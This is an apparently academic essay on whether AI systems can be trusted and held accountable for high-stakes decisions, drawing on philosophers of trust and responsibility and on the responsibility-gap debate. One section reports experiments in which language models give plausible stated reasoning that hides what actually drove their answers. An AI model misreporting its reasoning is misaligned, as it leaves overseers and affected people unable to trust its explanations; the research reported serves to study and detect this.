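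The philosopher Karen Jones tried to make the vague idea of goodwill more exact. In 1996 she added that we expect the people we trust to be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. She later gave up the appeal to goodwill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* recounts. If goodwill means friendly feeling, it leaves out the strangers we trust, and if it covers every decent motive, it explains nothing. Her simpler account in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* is that a person is trustworthy towards you in some area if she is competent in it and would treat the fact that you are counting on her as a compelling reason to act.

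A doctor might treat the fact that you are counting on her as a reason to act because of affection or conscientiousness, and Jones accepts either motive, but not fear. A frightened person keeps careful track of what you expect, but only because you might punish her, and she stops once the threat is gone. Self-interest fails in the same way. Jones takes an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which a merchant and an army officer both profit from using army money. When the officer's posting ends, the merchant keeps what he borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement.

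This complicates Parsons and Rodman's appeal to the doctor's stake in the outcome. If that stake is the threat of a lawsuit, it gives the patient a reason to rely on the doctor but not yet a reason to trust her.

### The argument against trusting AI

Two papers from 2020 use these accounts to argue that AI is not a proper object of trust. With one more step, their reasoning supports the limit on AI:

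Trusting someone means relying on them and also expecting that they care about you or will do what they owe you.

Step 2: AI systems care about nobody and cannot owe anybody anything.

Step 3: So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Step 4: Whoever makes a high-stakes decision should be someone the affected person can trust.

Conclusion: AI systems should not make high-stakes decisions.

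In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) defends the first three steps with two cases. A thief relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday, as she has all month, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her to. Brendan's doctor has treated his painful chronic illness for fifteen years. When the pain gets worse, he goes to her confident that she will help, and this is clearly trust. Hatherley argues that a patient's relation to an AI system is like the thief's relation to the homeowner, because the system has no motives and so cannot have good ones. A doctor who accepts a patient's trust also takes on an obligation, but it would make no sense to blame an AI system for a fatal misdiagnosis. People would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital.

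*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) reaches the same conclusion from a list of five conditions. We can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does, but it cannot betray us, and it does not act from goodwill or from a commitment to us. Ryan discusses an imagined robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light when its owner needs to get his wife to hospital. As the philosopher Herman Tavani tells it, the owner feels let down but admits that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, since the robot could not freely have done otherwise. This is awkward for Ryan, because Baier treats feeling let down as a mark of trust. Ryan says, as he must, that the owner's trust was misplaced from the start.

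Step 2 is less secure now than it was in 2020. Ryan wrote only about narrow AI, built for specific tasks, because he regarded anything more general as speculative. Today's language models can detect in conversation that someone is depending on them and adjust what they do. It is unclear whether they treat this dependence as a reason in Jones's sense. Her treatment of fear suggests testing this by removing the instruction or reward that would otherwise explain the behaviour and seeing whether the system still responds to the person's need. A system that passed would look a little more like the conscientious doctor and a little less like a clock. Ryan would probably reply that nothing matters to a system that cannot feel, and a behavioural test could not settle that. Passing the test also wouldn't give anyone a reason to blame the system when a patient dies, so Hatherley's point about obligation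 would stand.

Hatherley warns that patients who come to depend on AI may lose chances for trusting relationships. Ryan wants people to speak of "reliable AI" and to work on making the organisations behind it trustworthy. Neither paper argues for Step 4, so anyone who wants the conclusion has to defend that step separately.

Hatherley's paper also raises a problem for limiting AI to a support role. If AI is another instrument, like a stethoscope, patients still trust the doctor who interprets it. But he thinks a doctor should defer to an AI system that outperforms her. She would then still formally make the decision, but her patient would in effect be relying on the machine. The patient could trust her to notice when deferring would be a mistake, as long as she was still able to.

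### Trusting a hospital or an agency

Many people affected by high-stakes decisions never meet whoever makes them. Someone who applies for a disability benefit does not know the examiner and has no view about the examiner's goodwill. If they trust anyone, they trust the agency. Hatherley mentions this kind of trust in a footnote and sets it aside. Ryan accepts it, and says that people who use eBay rely on the website and its algorithms, and trust the company to protect them from fraud. A passenger can likewise resent an airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee.

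So a critic can accept that nobody can trust an AI system and still reject the conclusion. If a benefits agency adopts a system, tests it, publishes its error rates and corrects its mistakes, a claimant might trust the agency's decision even though a machine produced it. The agency would then satisfy step 4 without an examiner having to read each file.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would agree that trust in an institution has to resemble trust in a person in important respects, or it is only reliance. On Jones's account, the agency would have to respond to the fact that this claimant is counting on it. Managers who set a threshold for 100,000 claims respond to claimants in general. That may be enough for an ordinary claim, but a claimant whose circumstances don't fit the threshold needs somebody at the agency to take up the case. The reply therefore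 works best for agencies whose staff can and do reopen decisions, whether or not those staff made the original ruling.

A defendant in court can expect a fair hearing because the judge owes them one. They should not have to depend on the judge's goodwill, and a judge who felt particular warmth towards one defendant would be a worse judge. Of the two expectations in Step 1, only the one about what people owe applies here.

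### When reliability matters more

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies more bluntly to Hatherley. He says that perhaps nobody can trust an AI system, but we mostly care whether it is accurate and consistent. He compares complaining that it is not trustworthy to complaining that your vintage sports car does not love you back.

Mainz also points out that some philosophers define trust without reference to motives, so that an artificial agent is trustworthy if people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, by an expert panel, uses a similarly minimal definition. It describes trust in medical AI as giving a system discretionary power over a task, but adds that doing so risks betrayal. In an everyday sense, climbers trust a rope once they stop wondering whether it will hold. People can trust AI in this way too, but it is a poor attitude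 for a doctor who is meant to be checking the system, since it is close to automation bias. Choosing a definition does not settle whether patients lose anything important when the system that decides for them has no goodwill.

For some decisions, people seem to lose very little by relying on a machine instead of trusting a person. Suppose a kind doctor reads 80 scans in 100 correctly and a machine with no goodwill reads 90 correctly. Most patients would want the machine to read theirs. The doctor would misread ten more scans than the machine, and it is hard to see how goodwill could make up for that to the patients affected.

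The frail patient who wants to stay at home with a clear head is a harder case, because accuracy partly means finding out what she wants, and trust may help with that. Hatherley cites a review of research on trust which found that trusting patients are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and stick to a treatment. A system that chose better than doctors given the same facts might do worse in practice because patients told it less. The opposite is also possible, since some patients may tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell a doctor. This argument for keeping doctors in charge depends on results, which researchers can test, so it gives no reason to keep them in charge if patients do better without them.

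Trusting a doctor may still have value apart from the results of treatment. If the doctor overlooks the patient's wish, the patient can say "I told you, and you knew what it meant to me", and the doctor can be ashamed and apologise. If an AI system overlooks it, the treatment is just as bad, but the patient can only be disappointed. People value having someone who cares what happens to them, and Mainz's sports car example does not show that they are wrong to. But the doctor could care for the patient, explain the options and sit with her afterwards even if a machine had chosen the treatment. Valuing a trusted doctor's presence is therefore not enough to show that the doctor must choose the treatment.

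A patient may have no doctor to see because the nearest clinic is far away or the waiting list is months long. Her alternative to an AI system is then no care at all, so she gives up no trusting relationship by using it. Baier's shoppers, who keep buying food from a shop they no longer trust, are in a similar position. If the system only advises her, she makes the decision herself and AI stays in a support role. But if she needs a prescription, advice is not enough, and a rule that only a trusted person may prescribe leaves her without the medicine. Step 4 is more plausible as a preference to follow where a trustworthy person is available than as a condition on every high-stakes decision, and that preference has to be weighed against the harm of going without care.

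### What people say they want

Earlier experiments found considerable resistance to medical AI. According to *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI*, participants preferred human physicians even when the AI performed as well or better, because they thought it would ignore what was unique about them. This worry concerns the AI's contextual judgment rather than its goodwill.

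*Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (Sim and Choo, 2026) describes a worry closer to the philosophers' concern. It draws on research into advance care planning, in which people record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Participants tried prototypes of an AI agent that would represent their wishes. They asked whether it would make *their* decision or the *right* decision, and were wary of any system that seemed to improve on what they had said. The paper is short and gives no sample sizes, so we can't tell from it how common the worry is. The worry also applies to people, since a daughter or doctor may override a patient's wishes for the patient's own good.

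The most surprising results come from *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026), which examines how people react when AI enforces moral rules set by others. Participants read about a company that had appointed either an AI system or a human executive to check its ethical standards, then rated on seven-point scales how willing they would be to buy from it. When the company was a bank, the score also included how appropriate they found the checking.

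| Participants | Company | AI checks | Executive checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 259 US residents | Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| 396 Australian undergraduates | Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| (the same group, split between products) | T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| 299 US residents | Bank | 5.24 | 4.21 |

The participants preferred the AI in every comparison, although the gap was small for shoes and large only for the bank. The bank's prospective customers also rated the AI as having fewer ulterior motives than the executive (3.02 against 4.36), which accounted for part of the gap. Hatherley and Ryan hold that AI cannot be an object of trust because it has no motives. These participants liked it for much the same reason, since an AI without motives has no self-interest to pursue.

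The experiments do not show that people would accept an AI judge. Buying shoes is not a high-stakes decision, and the scenarios emphasized the company's financial incentives, so the alternative to the AI was someone with a reason to cheat. Nyilasy and colleagues themselves start from earlier findings that people resist AI as a moral decision-maker. But a claimant may well suspect an examiner of wanting to save the agency money, and applying a settled rule to a disability claim is often closer to checking compliance than to resolving a moral dilemma. Attitudes to AI in public offices may therefore depend on how much people distrust the officials it would replace.

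Even a large, careful survey would not prove Step 4, because it would measure whether people trust a decider, and the argument depends on whether the decider deserves that trust. Ryan, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, notes that deceivers often win trust and that trustworthy people are often denied it. Patients might reject an AI system because they wrongly believe it makes more mistakes than doctors, or accept one because it writes in a warm tone. A majority might also be content with a system that treats a minority badly.

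Attitudes do matter in other ways. If patients stay away from a clinic because a machine makes the decisions there, whoever runs the clinic should take that harm into account. A patient's wish to have a doctor decide is also a good reason to let a doctor decide for that patient, as with the men in the prostate focus groups who wanted a physician behind the result. By the same reasoning, a patient who prefers the machine has a claim to have it decide.

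### Whether trust depends on accountability

If trust is a separate reason for keeping AI in a support role, it should still count when nobody is accountable for the decision. In some cases it does, as when travellers trust a stranger to give them honest directions, though they could never hold the stranger accountable for lying. Formal accountability can even replace trust, because the more closely you monitor someone and the more heavily you can punish them, the less you need to trust them. This is why Baier's shoppers turn to security guards.

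A stranger who lies to a traveller about the way has wronged the traveller, who has every right to be angry. A broken clock also misleads people, but they have no grounds to blame it. Being able to betray someone or let them down seems to involve owing them something and being open to blame for failing to provide it. Being open to blame in this way is a form of accountability, even where no court or regulator enforces it.

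Mainz denies that trust creates such obligations. In his example, a doctor and his patient are both Jehovah's Witnesses. The patient refuses a transfusion that would save him and trusts the doctor not to tell his atheist wife that it was possible. Mainz finds it implausible that the doctor is morally bound to keep quiet. Many doctors would disagree, since they regard confidentiality as a moral duty as well as a legal one. Even if Mainz is right that a doctor's duties don't come from the patient's trust, an AI system still cannot have those duties, and the objection to letting it decide rests on the duties rather than the trust.

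That leaves goodwill as the part of trust that might count on its own. It matters most between a patient and a doctor who have known each other for years, where it is mainly a reason to keep the doctor involved. It matters much less to a defendant or benefits claimant, who needs a proper decision from a stranger and someone to hold responsible if they don't get one.

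## What it means to be accountable for a decision

People use "accountability" to mean several things, and someone who makes a decision can be accountable in one sense but not in the others. Suppose an examiner refuses a disability claim that a careful reader of the file would have granted. The claimant might say the refusal shows what he thinks of sick people (attributability). She might ask him why he ignored her specialist's letter (answerability) or demand the money she lost (liability). She could take the agency to a tribunal, which can question its staff and overturn the ruling (institutional accountability). Or she might hope that the examiner, once he learns what he did, will feel obliged to correct it (personal ownership).

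### Whose decision it was

A decision is attributable to someone when it expresses their own evaluation of the case, so that others can credit it to them or hold it against them. The philosopher Gary Watson set out this idea in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), a reply to Susan Wolf, who had criticised theories that hold people responsible for whatever expresses their deepest values. According to Shoemaker's *Responsibility* (2020), Wolf thought that blaming someone on this basis was like criticising a car's bent axle for the noise the car makes, because it identifies the cause of the trouble but nothing deeper. Watson replied that a person's values are not a faulty part. If the examiner refuses the claim because he thinks most sick people are lazy, his refusal reveals something important about him, and contempt is a fitting response even if nobody can punish him.

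A decision is therefore attributable to someone only if it expresses that person's own values or commitments. If a rule obliges the examiner to refuse every claim filed a day late, the refusal reflects the values of whoever wrote the rule more than his own. When a decision does express his values, anyone who knows of it may judge him by it, and he does not have to reply. They judge what he did and what it shows about his character.

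Watson's other "face" of responsibility, which he calls "accountability", concerns what people demand of one another and how they treat those who fall short. Treating someone harshly raises a question of fairness that merely attributing a decision to them does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives his example of a person whose "squalid circumstances" made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for the standards others hold him to. His cruelty is still his own, but it may be unfair to blame him as much as someone who had an easier start. Because "accountability" also covers the other senses, "liability" is a clearer name for being open to harsh treatment.

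### Owing an answer

Someone who makes a decision is answerable for it when another person can ask for their reasons and is owed a justification. The legal philosopher Antony Duff argues in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005) that responsibility, in the sense that matters to morality and the criminal law, is responsibility to somebody for something. The examiner must answer to the claimant for how he handled her file, but not for how he spends his weekends, and he owes no answer to a stranger who is merely curious about the file. Duff adds in *Responsibility and Reciprocity* (2018) that whoever demands an answer must listen to it seriously and be ready to answer in return. An agency that makes a claimant justify a late form but will not justify its own refusal does not meet this condition.

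Duff distinguishes prospective responsibilities, which people have before the event, from retrospective ones, which they have afterwards. The examiner has a duty to read the file, and later he may have to answer for not reading it. Asking him to answer for this presupposes that he already had the duty, so it would make no sense to ask the caretaker, who had no such duty, why he hadn't read the file.

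To be answerable, a person must be able to recognise reasons and act on them. For criminal responsibility, Duff requires this ability both at the time of the crime and at the trial. A defendant who understood what he was doing when he committed the crime should not stand trial if he can no longer understand the charge. Duff also thinks that grasping a reason involves emotion, because it means seeing something as worth caring about. Someone who could only calculate penalties might be deterred by the law, but could not take part in a trial, where the charge is that he did something wrong.

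The need for capacity at both times is a problem for AI systems however well they reason. An appeal can take many months, and by then the agency may have replaced the model. Even the same model will usually have only the agency's records of the case to go on. Its position is then like that of a new colleague who has picked up the file and can judge whether the refusal was right, but cannot answer for having made it.

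Philosophers disagree about whether answerability is one kind of responsibility among several. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), Shoemaker argues that there are three kinds, and his later work ties each to a different capacity. Attributability concerns character, so it requires cares and commitments, and people respond to it with admiration or disdain. Answerability concerns judgment and requires the ability to weigh reasons, so that the person could in principle explain why they chose one action over another. Accountability, in his sense, concerns regard for other people and requires empathy, and the fitting responses are gratitude and anger. He holds that someone can have any of these capacities without the others.

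One of Shoemaker's examples is a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her love reveals a great deal about her, but Shoemaker thinks there is no point in asking her to justify it. Angela Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, suspects that the mother does have reasons. She has a history with her son, and a woman who gave him up at birth would probably not feel the same. Smith also points out that a condition can explain someone's behaviour without being their responsibility. Nobody who knows that a woman has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder calls her a coward for staying indoors. In Smith's view, responsibility depends on whether it makes sense to ask the person for a justification, so answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility.

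If Shoemaker is right, an AI system with settled priorities might have something like a character, which people could admire or dislike, without being able to answer for anything. On Smith's view, priorities that a system cannot answer for only explain its output, much as a disorder explains behaviour. The argument for human deciders does not depend on which of them is right, because it needs only the weaker claim that someone who refuses a benefit or passes a sentence ought to be able to justify the decision.

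Juries are a difficult case even for that claim. In ordinary criminal trials in England and the United States, jurors deliberate in private and give no reasons for the verdict, which may send a person to prison for life. A judge cannot punish them for reaching the wrong verdict, a protection that goes back to Bushel's Case of 1670, after a London court had jailed jurors for acquitting two Quakers. The verdict is the jurors' own, and they are also answerable for it on Smith's account, because she requires only that it make sense to ask them for reasons, even if nobody is in a position to ask. Being answerable in this sense does little to help a convicted defendant who wants to know what persuaded them.

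Defenders of juries usually point to the procedure around them. The prosecution has to argue its case in open court, the judge instructs the jurors on the law, and an appeal court can quash a conviction. If these safeguards make up for a jury that gives no reasons, a critic can fairly ask why they could not do the same for a machine. One reply is that the jurors are the defendant's fellow citizens, but that reply depends on the respect people owe one another as persons, not on anyone explaining the verdict.

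### Blame, punishment and compensation

Someone is liable for a decision when others may blame them, punish them or make them pay compensation. The conditions for these differ so much that asking only whether a decider "can be liable" is misleading. Fair blame requires fault, which normally means that the person had enough control to act differently and knew, or should have known, what was at stake. Criminal punishment normally requires fault too, and a court with the authority to impose it. Compensation may require only a legal rule that connects the payer to the harm, and money or insurance to pay with. The injured person can demand compensation, while the state prosecutes crimes. Both kinds of case usually concern a past harm or wrong, though Duff notes that a civil case may be more about who should bear the cost from now on.

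Being answerable does not make a person liable. Someone who admits striking an attacker but pleads self-defence accepts responsibility for the blow and gives a reason for it. If the reason is good enough, there is nothing to punish. Duff (2024), in *The Reciprocity of Criminal Responsibility*, separates two stages of answering. Defendants have to answer *to* the charge, but have to answer *for* the wrong only if the prosecution proves it.

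An employer can be liable without having done anything wrong. Suppose a nurse negligently gives a patient ten times the right dose, even though the hospital hired her carefully, trained her well and gave her a reasonable workload. In England and much of the United States, the hospital will generally have to compensate the patient, because employers are strictly liable for negligence by employees in the course of their work. The patient gets the money but may never learn why the nurse misread the chart. Duff describes a harsher rule in English criminal law, under which a court can convict a truant's parent even if she told the child to go to school and punished him for staying away. Strict liability is easier to defend for compensation than for crime, because an employer can insure against the cost and pass some of it on, while a conviction condemns someone who may have done all she could.

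### A body that can question and judge

Institutional accountability is easier to check from the outside because it depends on a relationship between two parties, not on anyone's state of mind. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum". The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was trying to find out whether European Union officials were accountable to anybody, and he wanted a definition that would not count every kind of good government as accountability.

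The actor may be a person or an organisation. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, and need not be the actor's employer. The actor must have something to explain and must be able to face consequences. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, so he does not count public consultation before a decision as accountability, even when it is useful. But officials who expect questions later may well behave better beforehand.

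Under Bovens's definition, an official who publishes detailed reasons for every refusal is transparent but not accountable if no one has the power to question her or do anything about the refusals. An official who answers a tribunal's questions is accountable even if the tribunal finds that he acted properly, because he could have faced consequences if it had found otherwise.

The consequences can be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, faced court proceedings over allegations of nepotism, but Bovens also counts the damage that bad publicity did to her career. Someone other than the forum may impose the consequences, as when an ombudsman reports a fault and parliament puts pressure on the minister. Bovens also includes a forum's power to block or change the actor's decision. This makes institutional accountability comparatively easy to combine with AI, since a tribunal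 can overturn a machine's ruling as readily as an examiner's. The agency is then the actor that has to appear before the tribunal. This offers a good deal of support to critics who think that no individual has to answer for each decision, although an agency that can defend its general policy may still have nobody who can say what happened with a particular file.

### Taking the decision as one's own

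Parsons and Rodman mean something more personal when they say that doctors must own the risk of acting under uncertainty. A person who owns a decision accepts it as theirs, has a stake in its outcome and tries to repair what goes wrong. This is close to what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls responsibility as a virtue, which we praise when we call someone a responsible person. The encyclopedia lists this virtue separately from judging people for what they have done.

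Ownership requires that the decider knows about the decision afterwards, still cares about the person it affected and has some power to help. It involves both answering for the decision and repairing the harm. A patient can reasonably hope for ownership from a doctor, but no one can enforce it, because a court that orders a doctor to pay compensation still cannot make her care about the patient.

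Suppose a patient with no known allergies reacts badly to a standard antibiotic and suffers lasting kidney damage. His doctor checked the record and chose the right drug at the right dose, so she was not at fault. We would still think less of her if she said so and went on to the next patient. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point about a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We try to console him, but we would find it strange if he felt no worse about the death than a bystander did. The doctor may apologise, arrange the patient's further care and review whether anything could have warned her. In English law, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence.

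The reverse case is a surgeon who pays damages and accepts a suspension but never thinks about the patient again. He has been held liable and has answered to a professional body, yet he does not own what he did. Ownership is not always good for patients, however, because a doctor who thinks of a diagnosis as hers may be slower to give it up when test results begin to contradict it.

### Explanation and justification

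If the claimant asks why the examiner refused her, the answer can explain the refusal or justify it. "He was tired, and it was his fortieth file that day" explains how the refusal came about. "The medical evidence shows that she can still do her old job" offers a justification, which is good only if the evidence does show this and the law makes it relevant. Smith illustrates the difference with a person's height. You can explain why you are short, but it makes no sense to ask you to justify it.

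A justification in the full sense also comes from someone who claims that the reasons are good, defends them if the claimant objects, and accepts that the decision should change if the defence fails. An engineer who discovers that Babushkina's classifier recognised wolves by the snow has fully explained the output without justifying it, because the discovery shows that nobody should have believed it. Da Silva (2024) makes the related point in *Responsibility Gaps* that rules requiring explainable AI may help the public find out why something happened and still leave a responsibility gap, in which it seems that someone should be blamed for a harm but no one is an appropriate person to blame.

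Language models blur the distinction because their explanations read like justifications. A model asked to rule on the claim will write that the evidence shows she can do her old job. That statement may not describe how the model reached its ruling, though it is easy to read it that way.

Researchers have tested whether such reports are true by changing something that influences the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In an early experiment, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions. They wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test by adding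 hints to questions for newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39% of the time.

Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That method justifies the answer of 95, but the model had not used it.

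Written reasoning still has some value as evidence despite these results. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that when a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, its answer has to depend on those steps, and it becomes much harder for the model to hide what it is doing. A simple multiple-choice question may not require written steps. It is unclear which kind of problem a benefits ruling resembles, since a model might arrive at "refuse" from a few familiar features of the file and then compose the reasons. The models in these tests are also all old by now, and newer ones may report their reasoning more accurately.

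People are not very good at reporting what moved them to a decision either. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Smith discusses later work by Jonathan Haidt, who argued that people often make up justifications for their moral views after forming them. So a defender of human deciders shouldn't rely on the claim that people's stated reasons, unlike a model's, reveal what moved them.

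The more important difference is that an examiner commits himself to the reasons he gives. If he says that the specialist's letter was out of date, the claimant can show him the date, his supervisor can ask why he accepted an older letter last week, and he may have to admit that he was wrong. A model can also revise its answer when a user points out the date, but it has made no commitment to the claimant and faces no consequences if the reason was bad. Its stated reasons provide an unreliable explanation and a draft of a justification. The draft may be excellent, and it can become somebody's justification if that person checks it and is willing to defend it.

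Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, worries that officials will skip that step. He discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google AI system draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would review and sign each ruling, and the department hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale argues that the system would not be like a clerk who drafts opinions for a judge, because it only predicts the next word and has no experience of the hardship a refusal can cause. That is a weak reason to reject a draft, because the draft may be sound however the system produced it.

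Pasquale's other argument is better because it would apply even if the drafts were perfect. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a statute required a minister to consider what people had written to him about a sacred site, but he had relied on a summary. One of the judges held that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues" and could not simply adopt someone else's assessment. On this view, the claimant is entitled to have the person deciding her case think about it, and good written reasons do not show that the person did. However, the duty in *Tickner* came from a particular statute, and Pasquale does not want it to apply everywhere. He accepts that a computer can issue a ticket to a driver filmed running a red light.

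### Who can meet the conditions

Current AI systems come closest to attributability. The models in the kidney study weighed age and drinking fairly consistently, so their choices were their own if attributability requires only settled priorities. But a small amount of further training changed those choices, which makes the priorities look more like settings than convictions. Wolf would add that people do not choose what forms their values either, so the origin of a model's priorities cannot be all that separates it from a person. Whether the model values anything at all is a harder question, and philosophers disagree on how to tell.

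Liability and institutional accountability raise a different objection. If sanctions are meant to prevent the next mistake, retraining a model may work better than suspending a doctor. This is a good reason to retrain models, but retraining compensates nobody, and a tribunal can order only the agency or the developer to do it, not the model. Although only the people in a company can feel remorse, the company itself, unlike a model, can pay compensation, appear before a court and change its procedures, and it will still exist when an appeal is heard.

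| Sense | What the decider must have | Who may ask, and about what | Current AI system | Individual professional | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Values or commitments that the decision expresses | Anyone may judge the decider by a past decision | Disputed | Yes, unless a rule or an order settled the matter | Through its policies, though some deny that a company values anything |
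| Answerability | A grasp of reasons, both when deciding and when challenged | The person affected, about whether the decider met an earlier duty | Can draft reasons but does not owe them to anyone | Yes | Yes, through people who speak for it |
| Liability | For blame and punishment, normally control, knowledge and fault; for compensation, money or insurance and a legal link to the harm | The injured person or the state, usually about a past harm or wrong | No | Yes, though an employer or insurer often pays | Yes for compensation and fines; disputed for moral blame |
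| Institutional accountability | A duty to explain and something to lose | A body such as a court or regulator, about past conduct | No; the body can examine the system, but those who run it face the consequences | Yes | Yes |
| Personal ownership | Knowledge of the outcome, a continuing stake and some power to repair | Nobody can enforce it; it looks back to the decision and forward to repair | No | Yes, if they learn what happened and care | In part; it can repair the harm, but only its staff can care |

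## Whether an AI decision leaves nobody accountable

Suppose the agency with 100,000 disability claims a year stops using examiners and lets an AI system decide alone. In tests the system got 3% of claims wrong, against the examiners' 5%. The system refuses a woman with a relapsing illness. It had learned from old files to treat long gaps between hospital appointments as a sign of recovery, but she missed her appointments because she was too ill to travel. Nobody wrote that rule, and nobody at the agency knew about it. She goes eight months without money and falls behind on her rent. The system cannot pay her or appear before a tribunal, and everyone who worked on it can say they never decided to refuse her.

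Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the idea that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they sufficiently control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, it is usually clear who is responsible. The manufacturer states how the machine behaves, and a person who uses it as directed takes over both control and responsibility. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

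Learning machines upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn by trial and error where people will be waiting. One day they leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings after leaving the factory, and nobody in the building chose it either. Matthias describes a steady loss of control. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct each one. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so its makers can only test how it behaves. If it keeps learning while in use, it will make mistakes that nobody can remove in advance, because making them is part of how it learns.

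Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible for a loss. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, no one blames her and the public bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common in settings where people feel somebody should be held responsible.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for a reason such as the expense of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that trying the programmers or the commander for the machine's choice would be unfair, and that trying the machine makes no sense because nobody can punish it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this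 last point the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and credits Sparrow with its fullest statement.

Matthias and Sparrow draw opposite conclusions from the gap. Matthias thinks people will not give up learning machines, so morality and the law have to adapt. Sparrow thinks armies must give up autonomous weapons, because a war is just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it. He accepts that nobody may be responsible for an occasional accident, but he rejects a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. In his view, we owe our enemies at least this much, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Anyone who wants to bar AI from deciding disability claims on these grounds must likewise argue that the state may not refuse people a benefit unless some person is responsible for the refusal.

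Both writers consider putting a human in charge of the machine. Matthias dismisses the idea because his cancer-detecting program is for places without a pathologist, and he says that nobody would need such machines if an expert could stand beside each one. He dismisses it too quickly, since an expert may work faster or better with a machine's help. Sparrow accepts that human approval would avoid the problem for a time, but expects the pace of battle to force the human out of the decision. A benefits agency has more time, since a claim can wait an hour for someone to read it, and the pressure to do without that person comes from the cost.

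### Foresight and control

The developers of the claims system could not have known that this woman's claim would fail, but they knew from their tests that about 3,000 claims a year would go wrong. Matthias thinks such figures are no help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not rule out errors. This is a good reply if the woman asks who chose to refuse her, but a poor one if she asks who exposed her to the risk. The developers might also have foreseen more than they did. If a careful tester would have tried the system on people with relapsing illnesses, not doing so was negligent, and somebody is to blame in the ordinary way.

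Matthias's technical claims are also dated. He had in mind machines that keep learning while in use, but developers usually fix a language model's internal settings before release and change them only in updates. The agency can therefore test the exact version it will use. Researchers can also now trace some of what happens inside a network, as they did with the model that added 36 and 59. Nobody could predict every bad ruling this way, but we can reasonably expect developers to find more problems than before.

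*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, argues that users can be responsible for a harm even if they had no control when it happened. In one example, a driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. He could not steer during the seizure, but the chapter holds him responsible because he chose to drive knowing he might have one. It argues that people are responsible if they helped to cause the harm, could weigh the options and decide, and knew or should have known what might go wrong. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon meets all three conditions, as does an officer who gives a child a gun, even though the officer cannot control whom the child shoots.

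The chapter is right that giving up control is not an excuse in itself. But the driver seems blameworthy largely because we assume he should not have been driving. If he had gone ten years without a seizure and his doctors had cleared him to drive, most people would feel sorry for him as well as for the cyclist. Similarly, a surgeon may be right to perform an operation knowing that 2 in 100 patients die in it, and nobody thinks the surgeon deserves punishment when a patient dies despite excellent care. If the managers of the benefits agency tested their system properly and expected it to cut wrong rulings from 5,000 a year to 3,000, they look more like the surgeon. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. It should probably concede more, because in this case the managers foresaw that some people would be harmed in this way and were still justified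 in going ahead.

Sparrow's case depends on the principle that when agents act on their own ends, nobody else is responsible for what they do. This is doubtful even for human beings. A manager who puts a known bully in charge of complaints is partly responsible for how the bully treats people, even though he acts entirely on his own. The principle is harder still to apply to machines. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, by Oimann and Tollon, points out that Sparrow's machine is competent enough to relieve its makers and commanders of responsibility but not competent enough to bear any itself. Sparrow needs to explain why the humans would stop being responsible when the machine cannot yet be responsible in their place.

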